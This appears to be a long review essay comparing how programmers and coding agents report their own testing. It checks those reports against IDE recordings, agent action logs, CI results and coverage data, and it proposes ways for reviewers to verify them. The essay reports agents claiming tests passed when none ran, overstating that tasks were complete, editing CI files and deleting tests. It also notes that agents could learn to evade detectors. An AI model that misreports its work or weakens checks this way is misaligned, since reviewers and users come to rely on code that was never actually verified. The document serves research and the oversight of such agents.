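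In the same study, Beller and colleagues compared estimates of debugging time with the recordings. The developers and tool experts they interviewed thought debugging took 20 to 60 percent of their active working time, while the recorded users spent 13.7 percent of active IDE time in the debugger. Beller and colleagues suggest that people overestimate unpleasant tasks, as they had suggested for testing, but also that the interviewees may have counted time spent using print statements and external tools as debugging.

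Even the 13.7 percent figure is a poor measure of typical developers, because one user accounted for 334 of the 721 hours of debugging, or 46 percent. The longest debugging interval lasted almost 91 hours, and the researchers suspected that someone had left the debugger running. The result is compatible with developers overestimating their debugging time, but the evidence is much weaker than for testing, where the estimates and measurements mostly came from the same projects.

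Eighty percent of survey respondents said they used tests to verify possible bug fixes. Beller and colleagues did not check this against the recordings, which would have required looking at what happened after debugging sessions. They looked at what happened just before the sessions, and found that debugging rarely followed a test run.

### Developers who ran tests all the time

Direct observation can give a very different picture of testing from the WatchDog recordings, in which only 8 percent of sessions included a test run. In *How Developers Engineer Test Cases*, Aniche, Treude and Zaidman (2021) asked 13 professional developers to write tests for a small Java method while recording their screens and thinking aloud. The developers used tests to explore the program. When they wondered how it would handle an unusual input, they usually wrote a quick test and looked at the output. The researchers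 counted 61 such questions in a little over eight hours of video, or about one every eight minutes.

The setting explains much of the difference. The task was to write tests, so the participants had no new features to build and no reason to put testing off. The method was at most 30 lines long and needed no other classes, so tests were easy to set up. Each recording lasted between 13 and 68 minutes, and the participants knew that researchers would watch it. They were also a select group, since only 13 of the 94 people who signed up completed the task. The study shows how developers test once they have decided to do it, whereas WatchDog also recorded the time they spent on other things.

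Aniche and colleagues then surveyed 72 developers about the habits seen in the videos, and one answer didn't match what the videos showed. Seven of the 13 participants in the videos, when unsure what the method should return, accepted what it did return without checking the documentation. In the survey, 63 percent said they never or rarely assumed that a program's current behavior was correct when the documentation didn't cover a case. The two groups were mostly or entirely different people, and the survey described a slightly different situation, so nobody's answer was necessarily false. But developers may not notice this habit in themselves.

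The habit also affects what "I tested it" means. Suppose the online shop's code wrongly charges 5 euros for delivery on a 60-euro order. A developer who runs the code, sees the 5 and writes a test that expects 5 can truthfully say that the code has a passing test, even though the shop still overcharges the customer.

### Judging productivity and the effect of AI

Developers' ratings of their own productivity are only weakly related to the time they spend coding. For *Mind the Gap*, Beller, Orgovan and colleagues (2020) asked 81 Microsoft developers to rate each working day from one to five stars. They collected 1,479 ratings over five weeks and compared them with records of the developers' computer activity.

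Coding time explained 7 percent of the variance in the ratings, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.26. Adding the time spent in all other kinds of applications raised this to 9 percent. Accounting for some people generally giving higher ratings than others raised it to 34 percent, and adding facts the developers reported about their day, such as sleeping badly or having fewer interruptions than usual, raised it to 47 percent.

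In their conclusion, Beller and colleagues present the 47 percent as variance explained by automatic measures. This is misleading, because computer activity alone accounted for 9 percent. The rest came from differences between people and from additional self-reports.

The weak connection means that a manager could not replace the ratings with a count of coding hours and expect to measure the same thing. It doesn't show that the ratings were wrong, because a developer may spend a productive day solving one hard problem with very little typing. The study cannot show whether developers overrate their productivity, since there is no correct number of stars to compare the rating with.

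In early 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested whether AI made 16 experienced open-source developers faster. The developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. METR found that tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent, and after the study they still believed it had cut the time by 20 percent.

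In METR's study, developers thought a task that would take 100 minutes without AI took them 80 minutes with it, but it actually took 119. A developer who has just finished a task with AI cannot observe how long the same task would have taken without it. METR estimated this difference by randomly assigning many tasks to be done with or without AI. The developers' error was not mainly a failure to remember how long tasks took, because METR used completion times that they had reported themselves, alongside screen recordings.

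The slowdown finding is now out of date. In August 2025 METR began a new experiment with more developers and newer tools, but METR (2026) concluded that the data were unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI. Their absence probably made AI look less useful than it was. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), many developers were also running several AI agents at once, so the time for each task no longer measured how much they got done.

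Commentators have drawn firmer conclusions than these data allow. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post on the update, objects to claims that the new study found an 18 percent productivity boost. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, calculated a speedup of 6 percent across the whole sample. METR thought AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more (quoted in *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

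Developers in the second experiment again reported much larger speedups than the measurements showed. This time the measurements were probably too low, so the difference cannot be attributed to the developers. TFD estimates that AI sped up work by 12 percent on tasks where developers had predicted a large saving and by 5 percent on the others. This suggests that developers may have known roughly which tasks AI would help with, even if they misjudged the size of the saving.

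### Which statements people report well

The table below lists the comparisons from the smallest error to the largest. The order is approximate because the studies used different measures. The table leaves out the debugging survey because that survey compared different people.

| What people reported | Who reported it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start and stop times, noted during the work | One professional | 1% too low |
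| Working time, noted at the end of the day | Developers in Perry's study | 2.8% too high on average |
| Hours spent on an assignment | Graduate students | About 30% above the record |
| Share of coding time spent on tests | Eclipse users | About 60% above the record |
| Whether AI made them faster | 16 open-source developers | Wrong direction |

Programmers were most accurate when they recorded specific work soon after doing it. They were less accurate when they had to sum up weeks of work from memory, and least accurate when they had to compare their work with something that had never happened. Developers in the WatchDog study had to give a general estimate of their testing effort without notes, and people define testing in different ways. An error of 60 percent under those conditions is large but not unusual compared with the other studies.

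Some of the students, however, reported far too few hours, and some of the diary keepers regularly underestimated. Overstating all hours in the same proportion could not explain the WatchDog gap, because testing's share of the total would stay the same.

A verification claim such as "I ran the tests after this fix" is more like the diary entries than an estimate of testing time, so we might expect it to be more accurate than the estimate. But none of these studies measured how accurate such claims are.

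Researchers could use pull requests, in which developers submit changes for review before they enter the main code, to check programmers' accounts of their testing. Some projects ask the developer to tick a box saying "tests added" or to describe how they tested the change. The list of changed files would show whether the developer had added a test, and the continuous integration (CI) record would show whether the tests passed on the server. Neither would confirm that the developer had tried the program by hand, and a developer might have run the tests locally even if the server has no record of a run.

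If a project makes its developers tick such a box for every change, some may do it out of habit, just as some students typed a number only to get past the compiler's question. A false tick would then reflect the form more than the developer's memory or honesty, so researchers should count it separately from a false statement that the developer wrote out.

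## What coding agents report about testing and what their logs show

Unlike with programmers, researchers have both a coding agent's claims about checking its work and a complete record of that work. A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands in a loop to complete a programming task. The software around the model records every command and its result in an action log. When the agent stops, it sends the user a work report on what it did, often with a verification claim such as "all tests pass". Because the model writes the report but not the log, researchers can check the report against the log.

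### How often agents run tests

In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) counted the test runs in 7,745 logs of coding agents' actions on SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. The agent receives a bug report and the project's code, and must produce a fix. The benchmark then runs its own tests to check whether the fix works.

Agents ran tests 8.8 times per task on average. This average gives equal weight to each of 19 sets of logs, which cover 15 combinations of a model and an agent program (the software that gives the model its tools and instructions), four of them on two versions of the benchmark. Weighting every log equally raises the average to about 9.8. The averages for individual sets ranged from 2.0 runs per task for GPT-5.2 in mini-SWE-agent to 18.7 for Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands. GPT-5 ran tests only 4.1 times per task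 in OpenHands, so the model matters even within one program.

These figures can't be fairly compared with the WatchDog recordings, in which developers ran tests in only 8 percent of sessions. A WatchDog session lasted as long as the IDE was open and might include no change to the code, whereas every SWE-bench task requires a bug fix. The plugins missed tests that developers started from a terminal, while an agent's log contains all of its commands. The agents also began with the project and its test tools already installed. A fair comparison would give programmers the same bug reports, on computers already set up to run the tests, and record every command they ran.

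### Whether agents' own tests change the outcome

Frequent testing does not seem to make agents much more successful on SWE-bench. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analyzed 5,000 attempts at 500 SWE-bench tasks, all with mini-SWE-agent. In 3,000 of them, six models worked with mini-SWE-agent's normal instructions, which briefly recommend testing edge cases and leave the rest to the model.

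| Model | Tasks where it created test files | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 hardly ever created a test file but solved almost as many tasks as the best model. This result alone is weak evidence about the value of tests, because the models differ in many other ways. Chen and colleagues therefore reran four of the models with changed instructions.

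When asked to write tests, GPT-5.2 created test files in 466 tasks where it had created none before. It solved 359 of the 500 tasks both with and without the request, although with the request it solved 27 tasks it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved. Gemini 3 Pro solved 5 fewer tasks when given the same request. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner solved 13 and 9 fewer tasks, respectively, when told not to create test files. None of these differences was statistically significant.

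The experiment does not rule out a modest benefit from tests. For Kimi, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. Each model attempted each task only once per set of instructions, and models that wrote no test files could still run the project's existing tests.

Lin and colleagues went further by telling agents not to run any tests on 200 tasks and not installing the software that the projects needed. The average solve rate of two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, was 1.25 percentage points lower than with unlimited test runs, a difference that is also small enough to be due to chance. Claude Code finished in about half the time.

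One reason for the small effect is that an agent's tests often pass when its fix is wrong. Lin and colleagues examined failed tasks in which the agent had tested its fix. At least one of those test runs passed in 65 of 80 tasks for Claude Code (81 percent) and in all 52 for Codex. The exact shares are uncertain because the paper's counts of failed tasks are inconsistent. A passing run may also have come before the agent's last edit.

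After the agents had started editing, their test runs passed about as often when the final fix was wrong as when it was right. For Claude Code, 49 percent of these runs passed on solved tasks and 41 percent on failed ones. For Codex, the figures were 52 and 56 percent.

Like the developer whose test expected the wrong delivery charge, an agent that misreads a bug report can put the same mistake in both the code and its test. It can then truthfully report that the test passes, even though the code is wrong.

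Many of the files that agents create as tests also check very little automatically. A normal test contains assertions, which make it fail if a condition is false. Chen and colleagues found that on solved tasks where Claude Opus 4.5 wrote tests, it included an average of 5 assertions and 20 statements that only print a value. The other four models with enough test files to compare also printed more than they asserted. A file that only prints will finish without an error whatever the values are, so the agent has to judge the output itself. An agent that reports passing tests may then mean little more than that the script did not crash.

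### Who is in SWE-chat

No user relies on an agent's work report in a benchmark, so to study reports that somebody did rely on, most researchers have used *SWE-chat*, a corpus of real sessions with coding agents. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected the sessions from public GitHub repositories whose developers had installed a logging tool from Entire.io and agreed to publish their sessions. The tool stores the user's messages, the agent's replies, and the agent's commands with their results, and it links each session to the code that the developer eventually saved to the project. By September 2026 the corpus contained almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories.

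These developers, like the WatchDog users, are volunteers, and Baumann and colleagues describe them as early adopters. The corpus includes no private company code, and about 69 percent of it comes from Claude Code, so SWE-chat results mostly reflect one company's agent. Sessions that developers abandoned before saving any code may leave no log, which would make agents look more successful than they were.

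Users in SWE-chat corrected the agent, reported a failure or interrupted it in about half of all turns. But in 41 percent of sessions, the agent wrote practically all the code the developer kept. Developers in such sessions may know little about a change beyond what is in the agent's work report.

Three of the studies below draw on SWE-chat, in different releases. Where they agree, they are partly describing the same sessions.

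### How many work reports contain an unfaithful claim

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found that 162 of 435 work reports (37 percent) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the records contradict or do not support.

Yang and colleagues randomly selected 500 SWE-chat sessions and looked for one report in each. They dropped 33 sessions without a usable report and 32 reports that were out of scope or hard to classify, which left 435 reports. One researcher then compared every claim with the preceding conversation and action log, and a second researcher checked the result.

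To count as faithful, a claim had to match the records in its scope, its conditions and the version of the code it described. But the lack of a test did not by itself make a claim unfaithful. If an agent changed the delivery charge and then wrote "I changed the delivery charge", the claim was faithful even if the agent had not tested the change.

Of the 162 reports, 62 contained one unfaithful claim, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more. Most individual claims were still accurate. Yang and colleagues tested an automatic detector on 2,356 claims from these reports. The detector's published accuracy figures imply that about 480 of those claims, or a fifth, were unfaithful.

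The 37 percent covers claims of every kind, including how many files the agent changed, why a bug occurred and whether a new version is online. Yang and colleagues do not break the 162 reports down by type of claim, so the chance that "all tests pass" is false could be much lower or higher than 37 percent.

With 435 reports, random variation alone gives a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points either way. The researchers could not settle some claims because evidence was missing. They counted a report as having no doubtful claims if its only doubtful ones were of this kind, so the true share could be higher. They also took one report per session, so a report from a long session was less likely to be selected than one from a short session. Yang and colleagues call the result a description of their sample, not an estimate for the whole corpus.

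### What was wrong with the claims that users disputed

Yang and colleagues used a separate set of 339 claims to find out what kinds of claims go wrong. They started from 1,221 cases in which other researchers had found an agent misreporting its own work, and kept only those in which the user had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error. They then dropped 56 of the remaining 395 claims because the records did not show what had gone wrong.

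| Type of error | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% | Calling a task complete when part of the required work was missing |
| Misreported observation | 45 | 13.3% | Reporting 14 open to-do items when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 42 | 12.4% | Presenting one possible cause of silent audio as established |
| Evidence from the wrong place | 28 | 8.3% | Calling a new version healthy because of a check on the old one |

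The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some claims contained more than one type of error.

Only 21 of the 339 claims (6 percent) misreported the outcome of a check. In one of them, an agent ran a tool that looks for errors in code but filtered the output down to a summary line. The line showed how many files the tool had checked and that it had applied no fixes, but not whether it had found any errors. The agent reported "All clean," but a later check found a formatting error.

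Every claim in the set was a known problem, so these percentages don't show how common such problems are. The 6 percent, for example, is not the share of all claims about tests that are false. Nobody counted how many claims about checks the agents made in total, so the 21 false ones could have been among a hundred or ten thousand.

Misreported checks may also be more common among all unfaithful claims than among those that users disputed, because they are harder for users to notice. A user will soon see that a button still doesn't work after the agent claims to have fixed it, but would have to run the tests to discover that a report of 225 passing tests is false.

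#### The tests passed, but the change went to the wrong branch

In one of the disputed cases, an agent had to deliver changes to an existing pull request. A pull request follows one particular branch, a separate line of changes to the code. This one followed a branch in a fork, the contributor's own copy of the repository. The session went as follows:

1. The agent merged the changes and ran 225 tests, all of which passed.
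2. It uploaded the result to a new branch in the main repository.
3. It reported "Done."
4. The user saw that the pull request still showed conflicts, and questioned the report.
5. The agent tried another upload, which did not change the pull request either.
6. It then discovered that the pull request followed the fork, uploaded the merged changes there and confirmed that they had arrived.

The 225 tests did pass, and a reviewer who reran them would have got the same result. But "Done" was false because the pull request did not contain the tested code. More tests would not have revealed this. To find it in the log, the reviewer would have had to compare the upload's destination with the branch that the pull request followed.

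#### A mock client as proof that the plugin would start

In another case, an agent was working on a plugin for OpenCode, a program for running coding agents. After a rebuild, the agent tested the plugin's startup code separately with a mock client, a stand-in for the program the plugin normally communicates with. The code finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin "should start normally" and would not hang, but it hung when the user tried it immediately afterward.

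Developers often use mocks because they make tests fast and isolate one part of a program, but these tests do not check the part that the mock replaces. In this case, the test showed that the startup code could finish when the mock client responded, but not what would happen with OpenCode's real services. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent should have reported the 19-millisecond result, mentioned the mock client and said that startup in OpenCode still had to be checked.

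They classify this error as treating an intermediate result as proof that something works, and they found it in 56 of the 339 claims (17 percent). The agent hedged with "should", but its assurance that the plugin would not hang still went beyond what it had tested.

Correcting a disputed claim usually took more than one exchange. Half of the cases needed three or more further messages from the user, and the average was 4.3. The agent spent a median of 5.6 minutes responding and running commands, not counting the time the user spent finding the problem or waiting to reply.

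### How often users object to false reports

Yang and colleagues took their initial 1,221 cases from a larger analysis, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which combined 5,785 SWE-chat sessions with 14,789 from SpecStory, another tool that saves conversations with coding agents. Tang, Chen and colleagues used a language model to find episodes in which a user corrected the agent or objected to its actions, and a second pass to remove episodes that the conversation did not support. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93 percent of them genuine.

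In 22.6 percent of the 16,118 episodes, the agent reported inaccurately on its own work. Typically, it said that a feature worked or that an upload, test or deployment had succeeded, and the user's next message showed otherwise. Agents more often ignored an explicit instruction (38 percent) or misunderstood what the user wanted (27 percent).

This 22.6 percent is a share of objections, whereas Yang's 37 percent is a share of work reports. An agent's false reports could be rare and still account for a large share of objections if users had few other complaints.

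Between February 2025 and April 2026, inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of episodes, but the number of episodes per user message fell. The rising share therefore doesn't show that agents' reports became less accurate. For example, if users at first object 100 times per 1,000 messages, including 20 times about a false report, and later object 60 times, including 15 about a false report, the share rises from 20 to 25 percent even though users encounter fewer false reports.

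Even the rise in the share of episodes involving inaccurate self-reporting is uncertain. The share was 27 percent when developers used agents from the command line and 20 percent when they used them in an IDE. Command-line sessions were more common in the later months, which may explain some of the overall rise. When Tang and colleagues analyzed the two groups separately, the share rose in both, but neither increase was statistically significant.

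Users can object to a false report only if they notice it is false. Tang and colleagues could not count cases in which the user believed the report or fixed the problem without telling the agent.

### What reports leave out

A work report can also mislead by omission, for example if an agent mentions the test run that passed but not the one that failed. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found that agents in 5,115 SWE-chat sessions mentioned an average of 9.4 percent of their logged actions in the final message.

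Reports leave out most actions mainly because they are short. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched each claim to at most one action, so a report with four claims could cover at most 4 of 59 actions, or 7 percent. The claim "I ran the tests after every change" would count as one action even if the agent had run them ten times. The low coverage doesn't show that agents hide things, because readers don't need a list of every file the agent opened.

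Readers can reconstruct little of what a coding agent did from its report alone. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the types of actions in the session, such as reading files, editing them and running commands. The average score was 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match. Reports were only 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later had to change the agent's code, so an incomplete report is a weak sign that the code will need changes.

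The researchers also compared reports with the plans that agents had announced earlier in the session. Reports tended to match the log when agents followed their plans, but the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead. This could make reports of testing less reliable, because plans often end with running the tests. However, the researchers compared only broad types of actions, so their results can't show that agents reported planned test runs as completed ones.

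### Claims that tests passed when none had run

The most serious false claim about testing is that tests passed when the agent never ran any. In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand, the agent reported "All tests pass," but the only commands among the twelve actions in its log were text searches in the test files.

It is unknown how often coding agents make unsupported claims in real work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had hoped to measure this automatically by having a language model decide whether the log supported each claim. They tested the method on 99 claims that they also judged by hand. The model accepted 66 claims and the human coder accepted 36. The two agreed on only 56 percent of the 99, so the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's judgments. The hand-coded result doesn't show how common unsupported claims are either, because the 99 claims came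 from those that simple matching rules could not connect to the log.

Controlled tests suggest that it is uncommon for coding agents to report test runs that never happened. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, gave agents small repositories, each with a correct solution, a tempting shortcut and a hidden check. The study covered 14 combinations of a model and an agent program, with 18 runs each.

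Parikh compared the final message of each run with the command log and counted three kinds of mismatch: claiming that tests passed without having run any, carrying out a destructive command without mentioning it, and editing files but reporting almost nothing. Gemini CLI had a mismatch in 5 of its 18 runs and Claude Code in 2. Most configurations had none.

Parikh reports the three kinds together, so the five Gemini CLI runs may include several false claims about tests or none. Eighteen runs are also too few to rule out an occasional problem. An agent with such a mismatch in 15 percent of its runs would still have about a 5 percent chance of showing none in 18. Agents may also be less likely to lose track of what they have tested during short tasks in small repositories than during a long session.

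In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) found that Claude Code and Codex CLI had run tests before the final message in all 288 steps with a readable log. In 11 of those steps, Codex CLI still reported the task complete when its code passed fewer than half of the hidden tests.

### What the developers of the models have published

AI companies publish system cards, documents that describe how they tested a new model and what problems they found. These could be a good source of data on false verification claims, because a company can study sessions that outsiders never see.

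Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. According to a summary of the card on a company blog (Digital Applied, 2026), the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work was 4.6 percent, compared with 65.2 percent for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. This rate covers dishonesty about more than tests, so it does not measure false verification claims alone. If this large improvement carries over to everyday work, the SWE-chat results may be too pessimistic for newer models, because the corpus includes months of sessions from before the release.

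The same card describes problems in Anthropic's own use of Mythos 5. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), an article about that part of the card, the part covers 886 sessions and six recurring types of failure. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. Both could lead to false verification claims, but a list of recurring failures does not show how common each one is.

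Newer models are not necessarily more honest in every respect. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 describes the model as "less honest under pressure" than other recent Claude models. It was more willing to state things it knew to be false when instructed to. This differs from an agent overstating its results unprompted. None of these findings measures how often a model falsely reports that it completed a check.

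### How these errors differ from programmers' errors

The programmers in the IDE studies misjudged the share of their time that they spent on tests. Anyone with access to an agent's log can look up exactly how many times it ran tests. The disputed claims in SWE-chat were seldom about such counts and mostly about what the work had achieved, such as whether a feature was complete or a program would start.

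Exposing the two errors therefore takes different evidence. A record of hours can correct a developer's belief that testing takes half the week. A record of test runs would have confirmed that the agent with the misdirected pull request had run 225 tests successfully, and that the plugin had started in 19 milliseconds. To see what was wrong, the user needed to know which version of the code the pull request contained, and that the plugin test had used a mock client.

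Programmers can make the same mistake as agents. A developer may test a change on their own computer and announce that it works, even though customers use a different database. Nobody has checked several hundred developers' reports against complete logs, as Yang and colleagues did for agents, so there is no human figure comparable to the 37 percent.

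## Records and checks that can replace an author's word

A reviewer can check much of the claim "all tests pass and the bug is fixed" without asking the author. Four records help: the log of the author's actions, the CI result for the submitted version, the test files in the change, and a measurement of which changed lines the tests ran. These records prove different things, and the author can influence some more than others.

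### The action log

A coding agent's action log can prove that tests ran after the last edit and show the result. Programmers seldom leave a comparable record unless they use a tool like WatchDog or save their terminal history.

A test command in the log does not prove that any tests ran. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes an agent that was fixing a bug in Django, a Python web framework. Its edit used a name it had not imported, in a function that the test runner needed at startup. Both requested test suites crashed before they reached the selected tests, but the agent still claimed to have fixed the bug. Gao counts such results as unknown because the tests neither passed nor failed.

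Whether an agent can write to its own log depends on the setup. An agent with full access to the computer that stores the log could in principle edit the file. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich treat the log as independent evidence, because the software around the agent records each action. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) treats it as the agent's own record, because by default nothing else records the same actions. If the log omits an action, it may look as though the action never happened. The proposed remedy is a second record that the agent cannot alter, such as one from a gateway that its actions must pass through.

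In *Soei*, Khan (2026) built a prototype that chains log entries together by including in each a fingerprint of the one before. Changing or deleting an old entry breaks the chain, but an action that was never logged leaves no gap. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) therefore calls for sufficient evidence for each claim and a committed list of all the records, so that a missing one can be noticed.

Logs are also awkward to share. The 45 sessions that Khan examined contained 102,233 raw records, and 16 of those sessions included text that looked like passwords or access keys.

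### The CI result for the exact revision

GitHub starts a project's automatic checks whenever someone adds a commit (a saved version of the code) to a pull request. Each result belongs to one commit, so a reviewer can tell which version passed. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) explains how to look up a result by the commit's identifier.

Reports of completed work can be wrong. In one SWE-chat session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent uploaded a fix and told the user it was "already on that PR". The project had merged the pull request more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix. Comparing commit identifiers would have exposed the mistake.

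A check can succeed, fail, time out, be cancelled or skipped, or end as neutral or needing action. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* counts the overall result as a success only if every check succeeded. This rule would count a deliberately skipped check as a failure, but a looser rule that rejects only failures would accept a skipped test job. Even when every check succeeds, that shows only that the configured checks passed, and some projects configure little more than a formatting check.

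A code change's author usually cannot edit its CI result, but may be able to edit the files that determine what CI checks. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) reports that 2,383 of 33,580 pull requests from coding agents (7 percent) changed CI configuration files. CI runs succeeded about equally often with and without these changes (75.6 and 74.9 percent), and Ghaleb concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their regular code. The comparison can't establish this, because a configuration change can make the checks easier to pass, for example by removing a failing test job.

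Most of these changes may well be harmless, but a reviewer should read them before relying on the CI result. Many projects apparently skip this step. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) looked at agents' pull requests that changed both application code and infrastructure files, which can include CI configuration. Between 43 and 56 percent were merged without human review. Projects can reduce the risk by requiring a person to approve any change to the CI files.

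### Test files in the change

A pull request's list of changed files shows whether its author added or edited tests. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,387 pull requests in which agents had changed Java or Python code under test. Only 2,176 of them (49.6 percent) also changed test files.

Programmers may submit tests even less often than agents do. *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) matched 1,454 pull requests from agents with ones that people had submitted to the same projects at around the same time. Tests accompanied 32.5 percent of the agents' pull requests and 23.7 percent of the people's. Both shares are below 49.6 percent, probably because this sample includes changes that touched no code under test.

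A project's existing tests may already cover a change that includes no test files, and some changes need no new tests. In Dipongkor and colleagues' sample, 38 percent of the Java pull requests without test changes were mainly about documentation.

The presence of a test file proves little by itself, because the author could write a test that always passes. The list of changed files also doesn't show whether anyone ran the test. A change to the tests can even weaken them. In one group of Java pull requests whose test changes did not increase coverage of the new code, agents deleted 82 tests and added only 31.

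### Coverage of the changed lines

Coverage tools can also measure only the lines in a change:

diff coverage = changed lines that the tests ran ÷ all changed lines that can run

If an agent changes ten lines of the code for delivery charges and the tests run seven of them, diff coverage is 70 percent.

Dipongkor and colleagues ran each project's full test suite on the version the agent submitted. If the agent had changed tests, they undid those changes and reran the suite, so the difference between the two runs shows what the agent's tests contributed. They could do this for 213 Java and 1,664 Python pull requests, all of them merged.

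| Measure | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lines that existing tests ran | 61.5% | 27.0% |
| Pull requests with test changes: average coverage without them | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| Pull requests with test changes: average coverage with them | 86.1% | 34.5% |
| Pull requests in which the agent's tests raised coverage | 23 of 64 | 136 of 605 |

In 65 percent of the Python pull requests, existing tests ran none of the changed lines. An agent could truthfully report that all existing tests passed after such a change, but that would be no evidence that the new code works.

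The agents' own tests often did not help. In Java, this was partly because in many cases existing tests already ran every changed line. In Python, about three quarters of the pull requests without a gain contained new tests, but these ran other code instead of the lines the agent had changed.

Some of the low Python coverage may result from how it was measured. The tests missed 58 percent of the import lines that agents had added. Import lines normally run when Python loads a file, so the tests probably never loaded many of the changed files. Those files may have had no tests, or some test suites may have failed to start properly on the researchers' computers.

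The author cannot easily edit a coverage tool's figure, but can raise it with tests that run the code and check nothing. Full coverage shows only that the tests ran every changed line, so the results may still be wrong.

### One claim, taken apart

Suppose the online shop wrongly charges for delivery on a 60-euro order. An agent changes the code, adds a test and reports "All tests pass and the bug is fixed." To check this, a reviewer can split it into seven parts:

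| Part of the claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Tests ran | Look in the action log for output from individual tests |
| The run included all of the project's tests | Compare the number of tests with an earlier full run |
| All of them passed | Read the complete results, including skipped tests |
| They ran on the submitted version | Find the CI result for the pull request's latest commit |
| They ran the changed lines | Measure diff coverage |
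| The new test detects the bug | Run it on the old code, where it should fail |
| A 60-euro order should ship free | Consult the bug report or the shop's pricing rules |

The first four parts make up the claim "all tests pass", and the other three support "the bug is fixed". Software can check the first six for every change with little effort. The last part concerns what the program should do, so it can't be verified from any record of the agent's work.

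The bug may remain even if all seven parts hold, as in another Django repair that Gao describes. Programs often keep output in memory briefly, and a "flush" sends it on immediately. Django had a wrapper around its output that ignored requests to flush. An agent using the model Qwen3-Coder made the wrapper flush after every write, but explicit requests to flush still had no effect.

The project's own test failed on the old code and passed on the agent's version. The test wrote some text, requested a flush, wrote more text and then checked whether any flush had reached the underlying output. The writes had caused a flush, so the test passed. Gao exposed the fault by clearing the record of earlier flushes just before the explicit request. The agent's change also caused an error with previously working outputs that support writing but not flushing.

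### Comparing reports with logs automatically

Few reviewers have time to check every sentence of a work report against a long log. Yang and colleagues, who found unfaithful claims in 37 percent of the reports they sampled, built FaithDetector to do this with a language model, GPT-6 Astra. The model receives the complete report and the conversation and action log that preceded it, but nothing from afterward, such as a user's complaint.

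FaithDetector works in three steps:

1. It picks out the claims in the report that the records could confirm or contradict.
2. It compares each claim with the records, using the four types of error from the study of disputed claims as a guide.
3. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, and gives the relevant excerpts and its reasons.

For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They tested both methods on claims from those reports that they had already judged by hand. Precision is the share of the claims a method flagged that were unfaithful, and recall is the share of all unfaithful claims that it found. The counts in the table are estimates from the published percentages.

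| | FaithDetector | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 91% | 79% |
| Recall | 87% | 60% |
| Unfaithful claims found | About 417 of 480 | About 287 of 480 |
| False alarms | About 42 | About 78 |

FaithDetector, unlike the plain prompt, flagged one report that described a list as having "infinite scroll" when users had to click a "Load more" button.

In one false alarm, FaithDetector rejected an agent's claim that the command "npm install" had created a file called package-lock.json, because the agent had not checked afterward that the file was there. The log showed that the file had not existed before and that the command had succeeded. The human annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates this file. Too many false alarms of this kind could lead users to ignore the tool.

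FaithDetector's precision would probably be lower for an agent that makes fewer unfaithful claims. In the test, about a fifth of claims were unfaithful. If only 5 percent were, and FaithDetector made errors at the same rates, 1,000 claims would produce about 43 correct alarms and 21 false ones, a precision of about 67 percent.

The test also left out claims that the annotators could not settle from the records. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotations and the detector may share errors, and recommend using the tool to support human review. They warn that agents trained to satisfy an imperfect detector might learn to evade it.

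### A checker that believed too much

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried a model-based checker that did much worse, and they drew no conclusions from its verdicts. It accepted 37 of the 63 hand-checked claims that had no support in the log and rejected 7 of the 36 supported ones, so most of its errors favored the agent. In the terms used for FaithDetector, its recall was 41 percent and its precision 79 percent.

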